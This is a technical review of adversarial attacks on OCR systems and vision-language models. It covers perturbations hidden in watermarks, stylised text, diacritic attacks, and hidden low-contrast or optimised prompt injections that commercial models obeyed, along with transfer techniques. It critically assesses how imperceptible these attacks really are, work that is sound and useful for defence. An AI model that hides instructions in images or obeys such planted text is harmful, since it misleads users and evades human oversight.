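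When an attack adds or subtracts 16 levels at each pixel in the margin of a white page, half of the changes disappear because a pixel at level 255 can't get any brighter. The other half of the pixels drop to 239, raising the margin's standard deviation from zero to 8. People mainly see differences between neighbouring areas, and existing texture masks added noise, but a white margin has no texture to mask it.

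A white background also makes attacks harder. Chen and colleagues needed 72 per cent less perturbation to replace a letter on a grey background than on a white one. They attribute this to the grey background's lower contrast with the letter.

### What the quality measures miss

The L-infinity norm gives the gravel and the margin the same score. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) gives much the same information as the L2 norm, but in decibels and averaged over the image:

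PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where MSE is the mean squared change in grey levels. A higher PSNR means a smaller change.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) takes the background into account. It compares two images in small windows and averages the results, with 1 for identical images. For a window with means μₓ and μᵧ, variances σₓ² and σᵧ², and covariance σₓᵧ, it is

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)].

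C₁ and C₂ are small constants, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for 255 grey levels. In the white margin σₓ² and σₓᵧ are both zero, so the second factor shrinks to 58.5 / (64 + 58.5), or 0.48.

| Measure | White margin | Gravel |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change, in grey levels | 16 | 16 |
| Root mean squared change | 11.3 | 16 |
| PSNR | 27.1 dB | 24.0 dB |
| SSIM | 0.48 | 0.93 |

The margin is the less distorted of the two by PSNR, because clipping removed half the changes. Only the SSIM ranking matches the one a person would probably give.

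Chen and colleagues' results show the same pattern. They used their basic attack, which has no watermark, to change one letter in a word under both norms. In Arial, the L-infinity version had an SSIM of 0.66, compared with 0.97 for the L2 version. The L-infinity version changes every pixel it touches by the same amount, which causes what they call severe background noise on a white page.

SSIM has a different weakness on text, because it averages over the whole page. Erasing the bottom bar of the E in OPEN, for example, turns the letter into an F. If the bar is 12 by 3 pixels on a page of 1,000 by 1,000, the MSE is 2.3 and the PSNR is 44 dB. Fewer than 300 of the million or so SSIM windows touch the bar, so SSIM stays above 0.999. This change is far smaller than the speckle in the margin by both PSNR and SSIM, but only this change affects what people read. The L-infinity norm is larger for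 the erased bar, at 255 grey levels against 16 for the speckle, but it would be the same for a single black speck anywhere on the page.

LPIPS compares the features that a neural network computes from the two images, with weights fitted to people's judgements of distorted photographs. That makes it the closest of these measures to human opinion, but because the judgements were of photographs, a low score on a scanned page might not mean that readers see no difference. LPIPS also does not measure whether readers can tell an E from an F. None of the four attacks below has an LPIPS score.

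### Perturbations inside a watermark

Chen and colleagues hide the perturbation in a watermark, which readers expect to see, developing an idea from Chen and Xu's earlier attack. They first run an ordinary attack and find the largest area it changes, which turns out to be where the target word is. They then put a grey watermark over that area and run the attack again, using a mask to cancel every change outside the watermark so that the rest of the page stays white.

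The attack targeted Calamari-OCR, an open-source recogniser trained with CTC, and used its weights. The test images contained 1,092 single words, 1,479 sentences and 97 paragraphs in five fonts. Letter-level attacks replaced, inserted or deleted one letter to make another valid word, such as "pants" for "parts". Word-level attacks replaced a whole word with a random one of the same length. Both types of attack succeeded every time, with or without the watermark.

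The table gives the distortion when the gradient version of the attack replaced one word in Arial.

| Image | MSE, no watermark | MSE, watermark | SSIM, no watermark | SSIM, watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | 133.9 | 44.6 | 0.888 | 0.982 |
| Sentence | 15.8 | 6.1 | 0.987 | 0.999 |
| Paragraph | 23.2 | 12.0 | 0.984 | 0.998 |

Much of the difference between the rows comes from averaging. Chen and colleagues note that the longer texts have the same number of affected pixels but more untouched ones, which lowers the average change. Adding a large enough white border would make almost any attack score well on these measures.

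The columns are also harder to compare than they seem, because the figures for the watermark attack must measure only what the attack adds to a page that already has a watermark. The watermark darkens white pixels from level 255 to 174, which adds 81², or about 6,600, to the squared change at each one. A watermark that covered a tenth of a single-word image would raise the MSE by more than 650. Yet when Chen and colleagues used the same technique to help Calamari read watermarked words, they reported an MSE of 0.2 in four of the fonts. Compared with the clean original, the watermarked page has changed far more than the page from the ordinary attack.

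That comparison is fair if the claim is that the change looks innocent, since people may accept a watermark and overlook some unevenness inside it. Chen and colleagues report no test of this with people. They argue that readers are so used to watermarks that they ignore them. This is reasonable for a large "confidential" across a contract, but weaker for a mark on exactly the word that matters, which is where the attack needs it. When they moved the watermark about 10 pixels to the right of the target letter, the attack's success rate fell to between 36 and 45 per cent in four fonts and to 83 per cent in Courier. To make a whole paragraph look more natural, they spread watermarks evenly over the page, including some with no perturbation.

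Readability is untested as well, and they acknowledge that a grey watermark can make text harder to read. They have two remedies. One is to keep the watermark off the letters. The other uses the fact that many OCR systems convert colour to grey with the formula

grey = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B.

An attacker can replace grey level 174 with orange by setting red to 255, green to about 167 and blue to 0. People then see an orange watermark behind black text, while the recogniser receives almost the same grey as before.

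The watermark can also cause many errors without any optimisation. Calamari read every clean image correctly, but a plain watermark cut its accuracy to between 53 and 77 per cent in four fonts and to 7 per cent in Courier, which has thin strokes. An attacker who only wants to cause errors could use a genuine watermark, which would not look suspicious because it contains no adversarial changes.

### A background pattern that carries a message

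Yan, Huang and colleagues, in *Universal Adversarial Watermarking for Text Image Protection via Template-based Underpainting* (2026), extend the underpainting tile of Deng and colleagues so that it also identifies whoever leaked a page. They train two 30 by 30 pixel tiles instead of one, with one representing 0 and the other 1. An 8 by 8 grid of tiles encodes a 64-bit message, and mirrored copies of the grid fill the background. The loss keeps Deng and colleagues' two terms and adds a third that rewards differences between the tiles. To read the message, a program uses the mirror symmetry to find the edges of each copy, matches every square to the more similar tile, and takes a majority vote across the copies.

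The pattern reduced the recall of CRAFT, the detector that Yan and colleagues trained it on, to 0.1 per cent of its original value. Seven other detection systems kept between 49 and 77 per cent of their recall. The program recovered every bit of the message from the undistorted pages and after JPEG compression at quality 10, and 85 per cent of the bits after the heaviest blurring. Yan and colleagues also report that the watermark attack in *FAWA* hardly affects detectors, but that attack targets a recogniser, so this result is not evidence against the attack.

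The paper describes the embedded watermark as "visually imperceptible". That is hard to believe if it means invisible, because a single pixel may darken by up to 100 of the 255 levels, and the average pixel darkens by 9 per cent of the full range, or about 23 levels. For photographs of screens and printed pages, the average was raised to 12 per cent, which the paper still calls acceptable for reading.

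Yan and colleagues report no test with readers and instead treat lower average darkening as better readability. But backgrounds with the same average darkening can look very different. A flat grey page at level 232 has an average darkening of 9 per cent, and so does a white page on which 23 per cent of the pixels, scattered at random, are 100 levels darker. The grey page would look like cheap paper, while the white one would have conspicuous specks all over it. The published examples show at most that the text is probably readable. *AIRRI* also aims to preserve only readability, and its stripes and specks are openly visible.

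### Stylised letters

*Generative Adversarial Examples for Sequential Text Recognition Models with Artistic Text Style* (Liu, Cao and Zhang, 2022) uses decorative lettering. One network bends the letters by a chosen amount, which is only a style setting. A second network draws a texture, taken from another picture, on and around the letters. The attack retrains only this second network, so the perturbation is in the texture.

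The retraining combines a loss that rewards the recogniser's wrong readings with a discriminator that penalises visible differences. The discriminator is a network trained to tell adversarial images from normally textured ones. Each character has one fixed replacement, so 146535 becomes 521393. With full access to the recogniser's weights, the attack on six-digit numbers succeeded every time on all five recognisers tested. On six-letter words, the success rate reached 100 per cent at some settings and generally fell as the penalty for visible differences increased. Success rates were similar for lightly and heavily bent letters on most of the recognisers, which confirms that the bending doesn't cause the misreadings.

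Liu and colleagues showed 40 participants an adversarial image and its normal counterpart side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. In about 1,000 judgements on 100 adversarial images, participants chose the adversarial one 49.6 per cent of the time, with a reported margin of 4.3 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that the images are "perceptually indistinguishable".

The result supports the narrower claim that the adversarial texture looks as natural as the ordinary one in a short look. Participants had to choose the more realistic image, not say whether the two differed, so someone who saw a difference at once but found both textures equally realistic would also choose the adversarial image half the time. The average could also hide failures on individual images. If participants rejected the adversarial version every time for 8 of the 100 images and guessed on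 the others, they would choose it 46 per cent of the time overall, which is within the reported margin. Two seconds is also too short to establish that the difference is invisible.

The study doesn't show that the text stayed readable, because nobody had to read it. It also doesn't test whether the lettering would look suspicious in use. Both images in each pair had the same decorative style, which would look normal on a poster but strange on an invoice.

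### Accents added before rendering

*When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023) attacks systems that turn typed text into an image before reading it. Some developers use this step as a defence, because it removes invisible characters and other tricks in the underlying code. The attacker controls only the characters, not the pixels, so the attack adds combining diacritical marks, which are Unicode characters that place an accent or similar mark on the preceding letter. A search algorithm tries different marks and positions and keeps the most harmful, using the model's outputs and no gradients.

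Adding up to five marks per text raised the average edit distance between TrOCR's output and the reference from 0 to 12 characters. Five marks account directly for at most five of those edits, so the marks must also have made TrOCR misread other characters. The accuracy of a toxic-comment classifier that took TrOCR's output as input fell from 87.6 to 31.8 per cent.

They then surveyed 200 people on Mechanical Turk and kept 194 responses. In the first task, people retyped short sentences without the marks, and between 93.3 and 97.9 per cent got each reported sentence right. In the second, people judged which of 12 marked sentences were toxic. TrOCR's errors had led the classifier to mislabel six of these, and at least 93.8 per cent of people judged each of the six correctly. The lowest score on any sentence was 80.4 per cent, for "this band sucks anyways", where people may have disagreed about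 what counts as toxic rather than misread the words.

This survey is direct evidence that the text stays readable, and the strongest such evidence for any of the four attacks. Boucher and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that the marks do not affect comprehension. No group read the same sentences without marks, so the survey can't separate the effect of the marks from ordinary typing mistakes. Some errors do look like misreadings, such as "tube" for a marked "tub". The instructions also included a marked sentence with its plain version, so participants knew what to ignore. A reader without that preparation might do a little worse.

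Boucher and colleagues say that the marks in their own attack are noticeable, and argue that an attack needn't be imperceptible if people can still read the text. They are less careful about *FAWA*, whose watermarks they call "effectively imperceptible to humans" because watermarks are so common. People can still see a common watermark, though it might look innocent to them.

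## Text that machines read and people miss

Most of the attacks so far keep a machine from correctly reading text that people can see. An attacker can also try the reverse, hiding a sentence in an image so that a model reads it but people miss it, at least at a glance.

Whether a machine can read text in an image depends on the reading system as well as the image. *AIRRI* alters pages to keep machines from reading them, and Tesseract failed to extract the text of any of the altered documents. GOT-OCR2, a transformer, did much better. Its character error rate rose from 31 to 48 per cent, but its word error rate fell slightly, from 63 to 62 per cent. With a vision-language model, the result also depends on the prompt, because a model may transcribe faint words on request but leave them out of an ordinary caption.

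In a pipeline, hiding text would call for something like the joint detector and recogniser loss. Recent studies mostly attack vision-language models instead, and they use three mechanisms:

- real letters in a colour close to the background;
- pixel changes that an optimiser adjusts until a model represents the image as if it contained a certain text, whether or not any letters appear;
- a mixture, in which optimisation strengthens faint letters.

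### Letters close to the background colour

The oldest of these tests, in *Simple Transparent Adversarial Examples* (Borkar and Chen, 2021), needed no machine learning to make its images. Borkar and Chen used an online image editor to write short texts such as "Hello World" into photographs, then submitted the photographs to Google Cloud Vision's OCR. They started with letters 15 pixels high that differed slightly in colour from the background, and adjusted the size and colour until the service read the text but "time-limited humans" did not. They report that 90 per cent of 40 images met both conditions. In eight of the ten examples whose colours they list, no colour channel differs from the background by more than 10/255, well below the common limit on perturbations of 16/255.

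The 90 per cent figure is weak evidence both that the service reads faint text and that people miss it. Because the researchers tuned the images by querying the service, the figure measures how often their search succeeded, not how often the service reads faint text. The paper also doesn't report how many people looked at the images, for how long, or what their task was. The result is mainly of historical interest, as an early sign of a gap between human and machine reading.

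Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, tested newer models with three kinds of faint text: letters at 25 per cent opacity, letters at brightness level 5 on a black background (level 0), and letters at level 250 on a white one (level 255). They asked each model to output only the instruction in the image and counted a success if the output matched it exactly. Most models kept high success rates, especially on the black and white backgrounds.

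A program can easily detect a difference of 5 levels on a flat background, since a single threshold at 252 separates the near-white letters from the page. People see the light a screen gives off, and the three cases differ a lot in that light. On a standard display, level 250 gives off about 4 per cent less light than level 255, so a careful viewer might spot large letters. Level 5 gives off only about 0.15 per cent of the light of a white screen, which reflections in an ordinary room would easily mask. Black letters at 25 per cent opacity darken a white page by 64 levels and should be plain to see. Cheng and colleagues describe all three as nearly imperceptible, but they report no test with viewers.

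The algorithm in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (Zhu, 2025) hides text in the areas of a photograph with the most uniform colour, shifting every pixel in the shape of the letters by the full perturbation budget. The target model, LLaVA-Next-72B, had to pick the breed of a cat or dog from four options. The hidden text was an instruction not to describe the image and to give a particular wrong answer.

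Zhu compared this with two gradient attacks. One ran PGD on a smaller LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters. The other used the vision encoder that both models share. It pushed the image's embedding, the list of numbers the encoder computes for it, towards the average embedding of the wrong breed. The table gives the percentage of 500 images for which the target chose the attacker's answer.

| Budget | Letters, written once | Letters, written four times | PGD on the 7B model | Shared vision encoder |
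|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 26.6 | 35.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 16/255 | 48.6 | 65.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 32/255 | 69.4 | 76.6 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Without any attack, the model chose a wrong breed 9 per cent of the time. If those errors were spread evenly over the three wrong breeds, it would choose the attacker's target 3 per cent of the time, so the gradient attacks did barely better than chance. The letters clearly worked, although the figures slightly overstate their effect because Zhu reports the best of five font sizes.

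The comparison is weaker evidence about optimised text in general. Both gradient attacks targeted a breed, and neither was optimised to make the image look as if it contained words. LLaVA's image preprocessing also caused some of their difficulty, and Zhu had to rewrite it to get gradients through. The shared-encoder attack at 32/255 reached 12.6 per cent when Zhu added the perturbation after preprocessing, but an attacker who only supplies an image cannot do that.

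Zhu describes the attack as covert enough to evade human detection, again without testing viewers. This is doubtful at the larger budgets because the attack places text in uniform areas. A model can read faint letters most easily there, but people also see small changes most clearly in such areas, as they do in the white margin of a page.

Low contrast can make machines misread text too. *ArmorOCR* (2026) lists low-contrast text among the causes of OCR failure. *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (Ide, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models and found that lowering the contrast between text and background led to more wrong answers about the text. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) found that halving the contrast had little effect, but black print on white at half contrast still differs from its background by about 128 levels, far more than any hidden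 text would. Cheng and colleagues' results therefore hold for clean letters on flat backgrounds, and could be quite different for text in a busy photograph.

### Optimising an image towards a text

The optimised attacks rely on encoders like those in CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, trained together to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. An image of a printed sentence also tends to get an embedding close to the sentence's own, so an attacker can use the similarity as a loss.

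Balakrishnan and colleagues first measured this similarity without attacking anything. They drew 1,000 harmful requests as black text on white images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, in twelve font sizes, and told four models to follow the instructions in the image. They then compared how often each model complied with the distance between the image's and the text's embeddings, after scaling both to length 1:

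d = √(2 − 2 cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the two embeddings. With JinaCLIP, one of two encoders they used, the average distance fell from 1.265 at 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28 pixels, so the cosine rose from 0.20 to 0.41. Across the font sizes, a shorter distance went with more compliance, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93.

The smallest letters account for much of these correlations. Compliance rises steeply between 6 and about 10 pixels, where the models start to read the text reliably, and then levels off. From 12 to 28 pixels, embedding distance keeps shrinking, but Mistral-Large-3's compliance stays between 72.6 and 75.5 per cent. Embedding distance therefore seems to indicate whether a model can read the text, but not how it will respond once it can.

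In a companion paper, *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026), two of the three researchers turned the measurement into an attack. They looked for the perturbation that solves

maximise (1/K) Σₖ cos(Eₖ(x + δ), Tₖ(t)), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε.

Here t is the text, and Eₖ and Tₖ are the image and text encoders of surrogate k. The attack used four surrogates (CLIP, JinaCLIP, SigLIP and Qwen3-VL-Embedding), a budget of 32/255 and 100 steps. Each image took about two and a half hours. The targets were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL-4B.

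The starting images already contained the text, but in forms that models read badly, such as tiny, blurred or rotated letters. For each kind of damage, Balakrishnan and Mendapara selected 50 requests that both GPT-4o and Claude had followed as typed text but not as damaged images. They then sorted the failures by cause. The table shows how many failures, out of 50 images, point to trouble reading the text.

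| Model and image | Sign of trouble | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 6-pixel letters | Says it cannot read the text | 35 | 10 |
| GPT-4o, text rotated by 90° | Says it cannot read the text | 12 | 7 |
| Claude, heavy blur | Empty response | 39 | 14 |
| Mistral, heavy blur | Misreading | 20 | 5 |
| Mistral, 6-pixel letters | Misreading | 23 | 11 |

The perturbations also made the models refuse more often in some cases and less often in others, so success rates alone do not show whether a model could read the text.

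The drops are large, and they show that a perturbation computed only on open encoders can improve reading in closed models. Some of the improvement may come from selection, since images chosen because they failed once may do better on a second try. The paper reports no run with random perturbations of the same size, which would have shown how much of the improvement selection explains.

It's less clear what the perturbation does. Balakrishnan and Mendapara suggest that it can restore a text's meaning inside the model without making the letters clearer to the eye. But Zhu's results show that a budget of 32/255 is enough to write the words again in faint letters, and nothing in the objective prevents the optimiser from doing so. Showing the altered images to people would help separate the two explanations. The test would also have to establish whether people overlook the text, because tiny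 or blurred black print on a white page is not hidden. The study provides evidence about restoring machine legibility, but little about concealment.

### Faint letters with optimised help

*Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines faint letters with an optimised perturbation, which together may change each pixel by at most 16 levels on the 0–255 scale. The attack first lays the target sentence across the centre of a photograph and shifts each pixel inside the letters by 16 levels, so letters on a grey area at level 120 have level 136 or 104. The optimiser then adjusts the size and angle of the letters along with a perturbation over the whole image. Because the letters already reach the 16-level limit, the perturbation can only weaken them, but it can shift pixels outside them by up to 16 levels.

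The surrogates are three CLIP-type encoders. The attack alters the photograph to make it more similar to both the text embedding of the target sentence and the embedding of a picture of that sentence in white letters on black. The loss compares the photograph with this target picture both as a whole and patch by patch. The program also updates the target picture throughout the attack, moving it closer to the sentence's text embedding and away from the attacked photograph. Ding and colleagues found that these updates make the result transfer better.

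The attack was tested on 100 photographs that four commercial models had to caption and on 100 science questions with images. The target output was a sentence such as "Search ICML website" in the caption task and "None of above" in the question task. Another language model scored each output's similarity to the target from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success.

| Target | Captions, success | Captions, mean similarity | Questions, success | Questions, mean similarity |
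|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 0.339 | 82% | 0.820 |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 0.249 | 58% | 0.576 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 81% | 0.348 | 79% | 0.787 |
| Claude-4.5 | 7% | 0.029 | 2% | 0.020 |

The caption results are weaker than they look. If GPT-4o's mean similarity over all the images is 0.339 and 74 per cent succeeded, the successes average at most 0.46. Ding and colleagues describe the success criterion as requiring the exact sentence, but a typical success only resembles that sentence. This fits the pattern that exact strings rarely transfer between models. On 1,000 images, the caption success rate was 65 per cent for GPT-4o, 54 per cent for GPT-5 and 73 per cent for Gemini-2.5.

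The question results are more convincing. The success rate and mean similarity are nearly equal, so almost every success must have matched the target in full. GPT-4o seldom answers "None of above" without a successful attack, so the rate is probably not inflated much by this being a natural answer to a multiple-choice question. Three of the five older attacks that Ding and colleagues tried with the same target produced this answer at most 2 per cent of the time.

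Removing one part of the attack at a time shows what each contributes on GPT-4o. The caption success rate falls from 74 to 54 per cent without the faint letters, so the optimised perturbation works fairly well alone. It falls to 22 per cent without the picture of the sentence as a target, but only to 70 without the text embedding. If the image contains no letters, steering it towards a picture of the words evidently works much better than steering it towards the words themselves. Ding and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between how such encoders represent images and text.

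Ding and colleagues reported that the faint letters had little influence without the perturbation unless they explicitly asked the model about text in the image. This seems to conflict with Zhu's results, where faint letters alone misled the model in up to 65 per cent of cases at the same budget. However, Zhu's letters spelled out a command, were placed in the flattest part of the photograph and appeared up to eight times, while Ding and colleagues wrote only the desired output, once, across the centre. The target models also differed. Together, the studies suggest that wording and placement matter a good deal, though neither tested this directly.

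Ding and colleagues call the result imperceptible because it stays within the budget, and they judge from example images that the changes are hard to notice. They did not show the images to independent viewers.

### Reading a text and acting on it

A model can read an instruction in an image without following it. Zhu tested this with visible letters on a photograph of a tiger. Every model tested could report the text when asked. When the text was an instruction to say "Hello" instead of describing the image, only LLaVA-72B, Qwen-VL-Max and the GPT-4 models obeyed, and only the GPT-4 models followed an instruction to treat the tiger as a cat. One photograph is weak evidence, but Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale, using images that contained an instruction to answer a question about the picture with the single word "sorry".

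| Model | Obeyed at 25% opacity | Obeyed at 100% opacity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 49.0% | 90.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34 billion parameters | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 72 billion parameters | 24.7% | 68.8% |

The smaller models often transcribed such instructions correctly, so misreading alone doesn't explain why they rarely obeyed them. The scoring was strict, and an answer such as "Sorry, it's a dog" would count as a failure. Size doesn't fully explain the results either, since InternVL-2.5 obeyed about 25 per cent of the time with 38 billion parameters but under 2 per cent with 78 billion.

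The user's prompt also matters. When Cheng and colleagues added "ignore the text in the image", the rate at full opacity fell from 90 to 42 per cent for the large Qwen model and from 60 to 12 per cent for GPT-4o, although the letters were as legible as before.

Success rates for hidden instructions set a lower limit on how legible the text is to a model. A model that gives an answer it would hardly give by chance has almost certainly processed the text in some form, but it may also read every word without giving that answer. In the test with 6-pixel letters, GPT-4o gave 25 fewer responses after optimisation saying that it couldn't read the text, but the attack succeeded on only one of the 50 images. The success rate alone would suggest that the perturbation had almost no effect.

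| Study | What the hidden text had to achieve | Test with people |
|---|---|---|
| Borkar and Chen | Transcription | Claimed, without details |
| Cheng and colleagues, near-black and near-white letters | Transcription | None |
| Cheng and colleagues, 25% opacity | Transcription and, separately, obedience | None |
| Zhu, faint letters | Obedience | None |
| Balakrishnan and Mendapara | Obedience, with failures sorted by cause | None |
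| Ding and colleagues | An output similar to the hidden text | None |

Ding and colleagues' measure may not distinguish captions that report text in an image from captions that pass it on as an instruction. A caption that mentions a sign with the words "Search ICML website" might pass the threshold, and so might one that tells the user to search the site, though only the second would affect what the user does next.

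The last column shows the larger gap. These studies give good evidence that models can read or act on text within small pixel budgets, but almost no evidence that people miss it.

### Text that people read and models miss

Machines can also read text that people miss, and the evidence from people is much better here than for the opposite case. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) introduces Decoy-Bench, a set of 300 images that each contain two texts in the same place, one formed by thin, sharp outlines and the other by soft shading. In the example that gives the paper its title, the outlines spell "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading spells "HAPPY HUMAN".

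Ten people typed out the text they could read. Two people read each image, with no time limit. Six models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families did the same task twice, once with a plain request to transcribe all the text and once with a prompt that explained the two layers. The table shows the percentage of texts read without error. For the models, it gives the range across all six models and both prompts.

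| Image size | Text | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 pixels | Outlines | 99.7 | 80.3–99.7 |
| 512 × 512 pixels | Shading | 96.3 | 0.0–1.0 |
| 64 × 64 pixels | Outlines | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 64 × 64 pixels | Shading | 98.7 | 93.7–100.0 |

At full size, people read both texts in 96 per cent of the images, while the models read almost only the outlines. The explanatory prompt made most of the models output a second text more often, but that text was usually invented and unrelated to the shading. The same models read the shading almost perfectly once the images were small enough for the outlines to disappear, so the shading was not too faint for them. The sharp outlines probably masked it, although İncidelen and colleagues did not test the shading alone at full size. They also note that they used only one lettering style, English text and ten readers.

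In *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in 1,076 real-world images from a content-moderation system. The images, mostly profile photos, have web addresses, contact details or slogans worked into the broad shapes of the picture. People can read this text directly or by squinting. On a scale based on edit distance, where 100 is a perfect transcription, six people scored 98.6, Qwen3-VL-235B 24.4, Claude Opus 5 22.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.2 and GPT-6 Astra 8.3. Since the set contains only this kind of text, the scores don't show how often models miss text in ordinary pictures.

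Fine detail is again a large part of the problem. When Peng and colleagues blurred the images, the score of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, rose from 26 to 39. It rose from 29 to 67 when they also limited the image to 64 visual tokens. But shrinking the images to 40 by 40 pixels helped only some of the larger models. Gemini's score rose to 45, while Claude's fell to 11 and GPT-6 Astra's to 6.

Peng and colleagues also examined the internal features of Qwen3.5-9B's vision encoder on synthetic images. A simple classifier trained on those features detected hidden text almost perfectly but was much worse at identifying the characters. Some information about a text can thus reach a model's encoder even when the model outputs that there is none. After further training on such synthetic images, the model's score on the unaltered moderation images rose from 26.5 to 88.6.

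## Transfer to other OCR engines and vision-language models

A perturbation transfers when it succeeds on a system that the attacker didn't use to compute it. For example, an attacker might perturb an image of the word OPEN until a surrogate misreads it, then submit the image to another system. Published success rates for text range from 0 to 100 per cent, partly because studies define success differently.

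| Degree of transfer | Surrogate's output | Output needed from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | OPFN | Anything except OPEN, such as 0PEN |
| Same wrong string | OPFN, which the attacker didn't choose | OPFN |
| Chosen string | OVEN, as the attacker planned | OVEN |

Attacks that aim for a chosen string are the hardest to transfer, because no other error counts as success. Their success is also the clearest evidence of transfer, since the target model would hardly ever output that string by accident. A success rate that counts any error may include mistakes the target also makes on clean images.

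### Why perturbations transfer

The linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which a full-budget step on n pixels changes the output by ε·m·n, also shows how little two systems need to have in common. Suppose that the step follows a surrogate's gradient instead of the target's own, and that the target's weights have the same sign as the surrogate's at a fraction q of the pixels. If all the target's weights have size m, its output changes by

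ε · m · n · (2q − 1).

Perfect agreement gives the earlier figure of about 100·m for a word crop of 100 by 32 pixels at 8/255. Agreement at 55 per cent of the pixels gives 10·m, while random noise of the same size typically gives less than 2·m. Agreement slightly above chance is therefore enough to push the target towards an error, but not to make it output a chosen string, which requires every letter to be correct.

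One proposed cause of this agreement is that networks trained for similar tasks learn similar features. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, looked for such features with a measure called centred kernel alignment:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

X and Y hold the features of two layers, with one row per image and each column shifted to average zero, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if both layers arrange the images in the same pattern, apart from rotation and overall scale. Nie and colleagues used 1,000 photographs to compare the last five layers of two CLIP image encoders with those of two open VLMs. Some layers before the last were more alike than the final layers. Their attack, O-Attack, therefore targets several late layers at once. It transferred better than six earlier attacks.

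This supports the idea of shared features but doesn't prove it. The measure compares features on clean images, not how those features respond to small pixel changes, and O-Attack differs from the earlier attacks in other ways.

Another proposed cause of transfer is similar training data, but it does not guarantee much transfer. The five scene text recognisers that Xu and colleagues attacked in 2020 were all trained on the same 14.4 million synthetic word images, but perturbations computed on one fooled another only 6 to 33 per cent of the time. These rates are probably low in part because the attack stopped as soon as the surrogate's output changed, which left little margin for a different model.

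Sharing a decoder type with the target didn't help much either. RARE and TRBA both have attention decoders, but RARE was the easiest target for every surrogate, including the three trained with CTC, and TRBA was the hardest. How fragile the target was apparently mattered more than how closely it resembled the surrogate.

### Keeping a perturbation from fitting one surrogate

An attack can fit its surrogate too closely, much as a model can memorise its training data. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred transfer attacks on image classifiers. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 photographs that each of three models misclassified when the attacks used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255. VGG-16 is another convolutional network, and ViT is a transformer.

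| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
| Ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 |
| Ten steps with momentum, gradient corrected using nearby images | 99.6 | 70.8 | 31.9 |

Going from one step to ten doubled the success rate on the surrogate but cut it by a third on VGG-16. Momentum more than made up for that loss. It adds each new gradient to a running total:

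gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₁, xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)).

The factor μ sets how much of the old total remains, and ‖∇ₓJ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. If one pixel's scaled gradient is 3, −1, 3 and −1 in four successive steps, then without momentum the pixel moves up, down, up and down, and ends where it started. With μ at 1, the running total is 3, 2, 5 and 4, so the pixel moves up every time. Momentum favours directions that persist across steps over directions that depend on the surrogate's exact response at a single point.

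An ensemble attack tries to lower the summed loss of several surrogates. A pixel change that lowers one surrogate's loss by 3 but raises another's by 3 leaves the sum unchanged, while a change that lowers both by 1 reduces it by 2. The attack therefore favours changes that work on all the surrogates, which may also work on the target.

Random resizing and cropping are also meant to keep the attack from depending on quirks of the surrogate, but they require only one model. The program resizes or shifts the image before each gradient computation, so a pattern that works only at one exact alignment with the surrogate's grid does little to improve the attack's average score. Differentiable JPEG compression discourages patterns too fine to survive compression.

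These methods need some care with text, because a crop that removes a letter also changes the correct reading. For this reason, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2024) used random scaling but avoided shifts and rotations in *Research on Black-box Attack Algorithm by Targeting ID Card Text Recognition*.

### Word images on Baidu's OCR service

In 2020, Xu and colleagues sent adversarial versions of 800 word images, selected from seven standard datasets, to the commercial service Baidu OCR. With CRNN as the surrogate, they report success rates of 26.70 per cent for targeted perturbations and 22.31 per cent for untargeted ones. With TRBA, the rates were 25.05 and 20.90 per cent.

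The targeted rates probably count any error, not just the chosen string. Xu and colleagues define success as an output that differs from the true text, and their two examples of targeted attacks on Baidu are "wrapper" for "wrappers" and "9raphic" for "graphic". Each is one edit from the original, whereas their main targeted test replaced two characters. The targeted rates may be slightly higher because the perturbations were larger. On ICDAR 2013, for example, the average L2 distance for CRNN was 1.35 for targeted attacks and 1.00 for untargeted ones.

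They don't report how they selected the 800 images, which version of Baidu's service they used, or how many of the clean images it misread. They mention that Baidu's character set may differ from their models', which could cause errors even without an attack. None of the four rates corresponds to a whole number of images out of 800, so the rates may be averages over the datasets. Some perturbations probably transferred, but the true rate could be well below 20 per cent.

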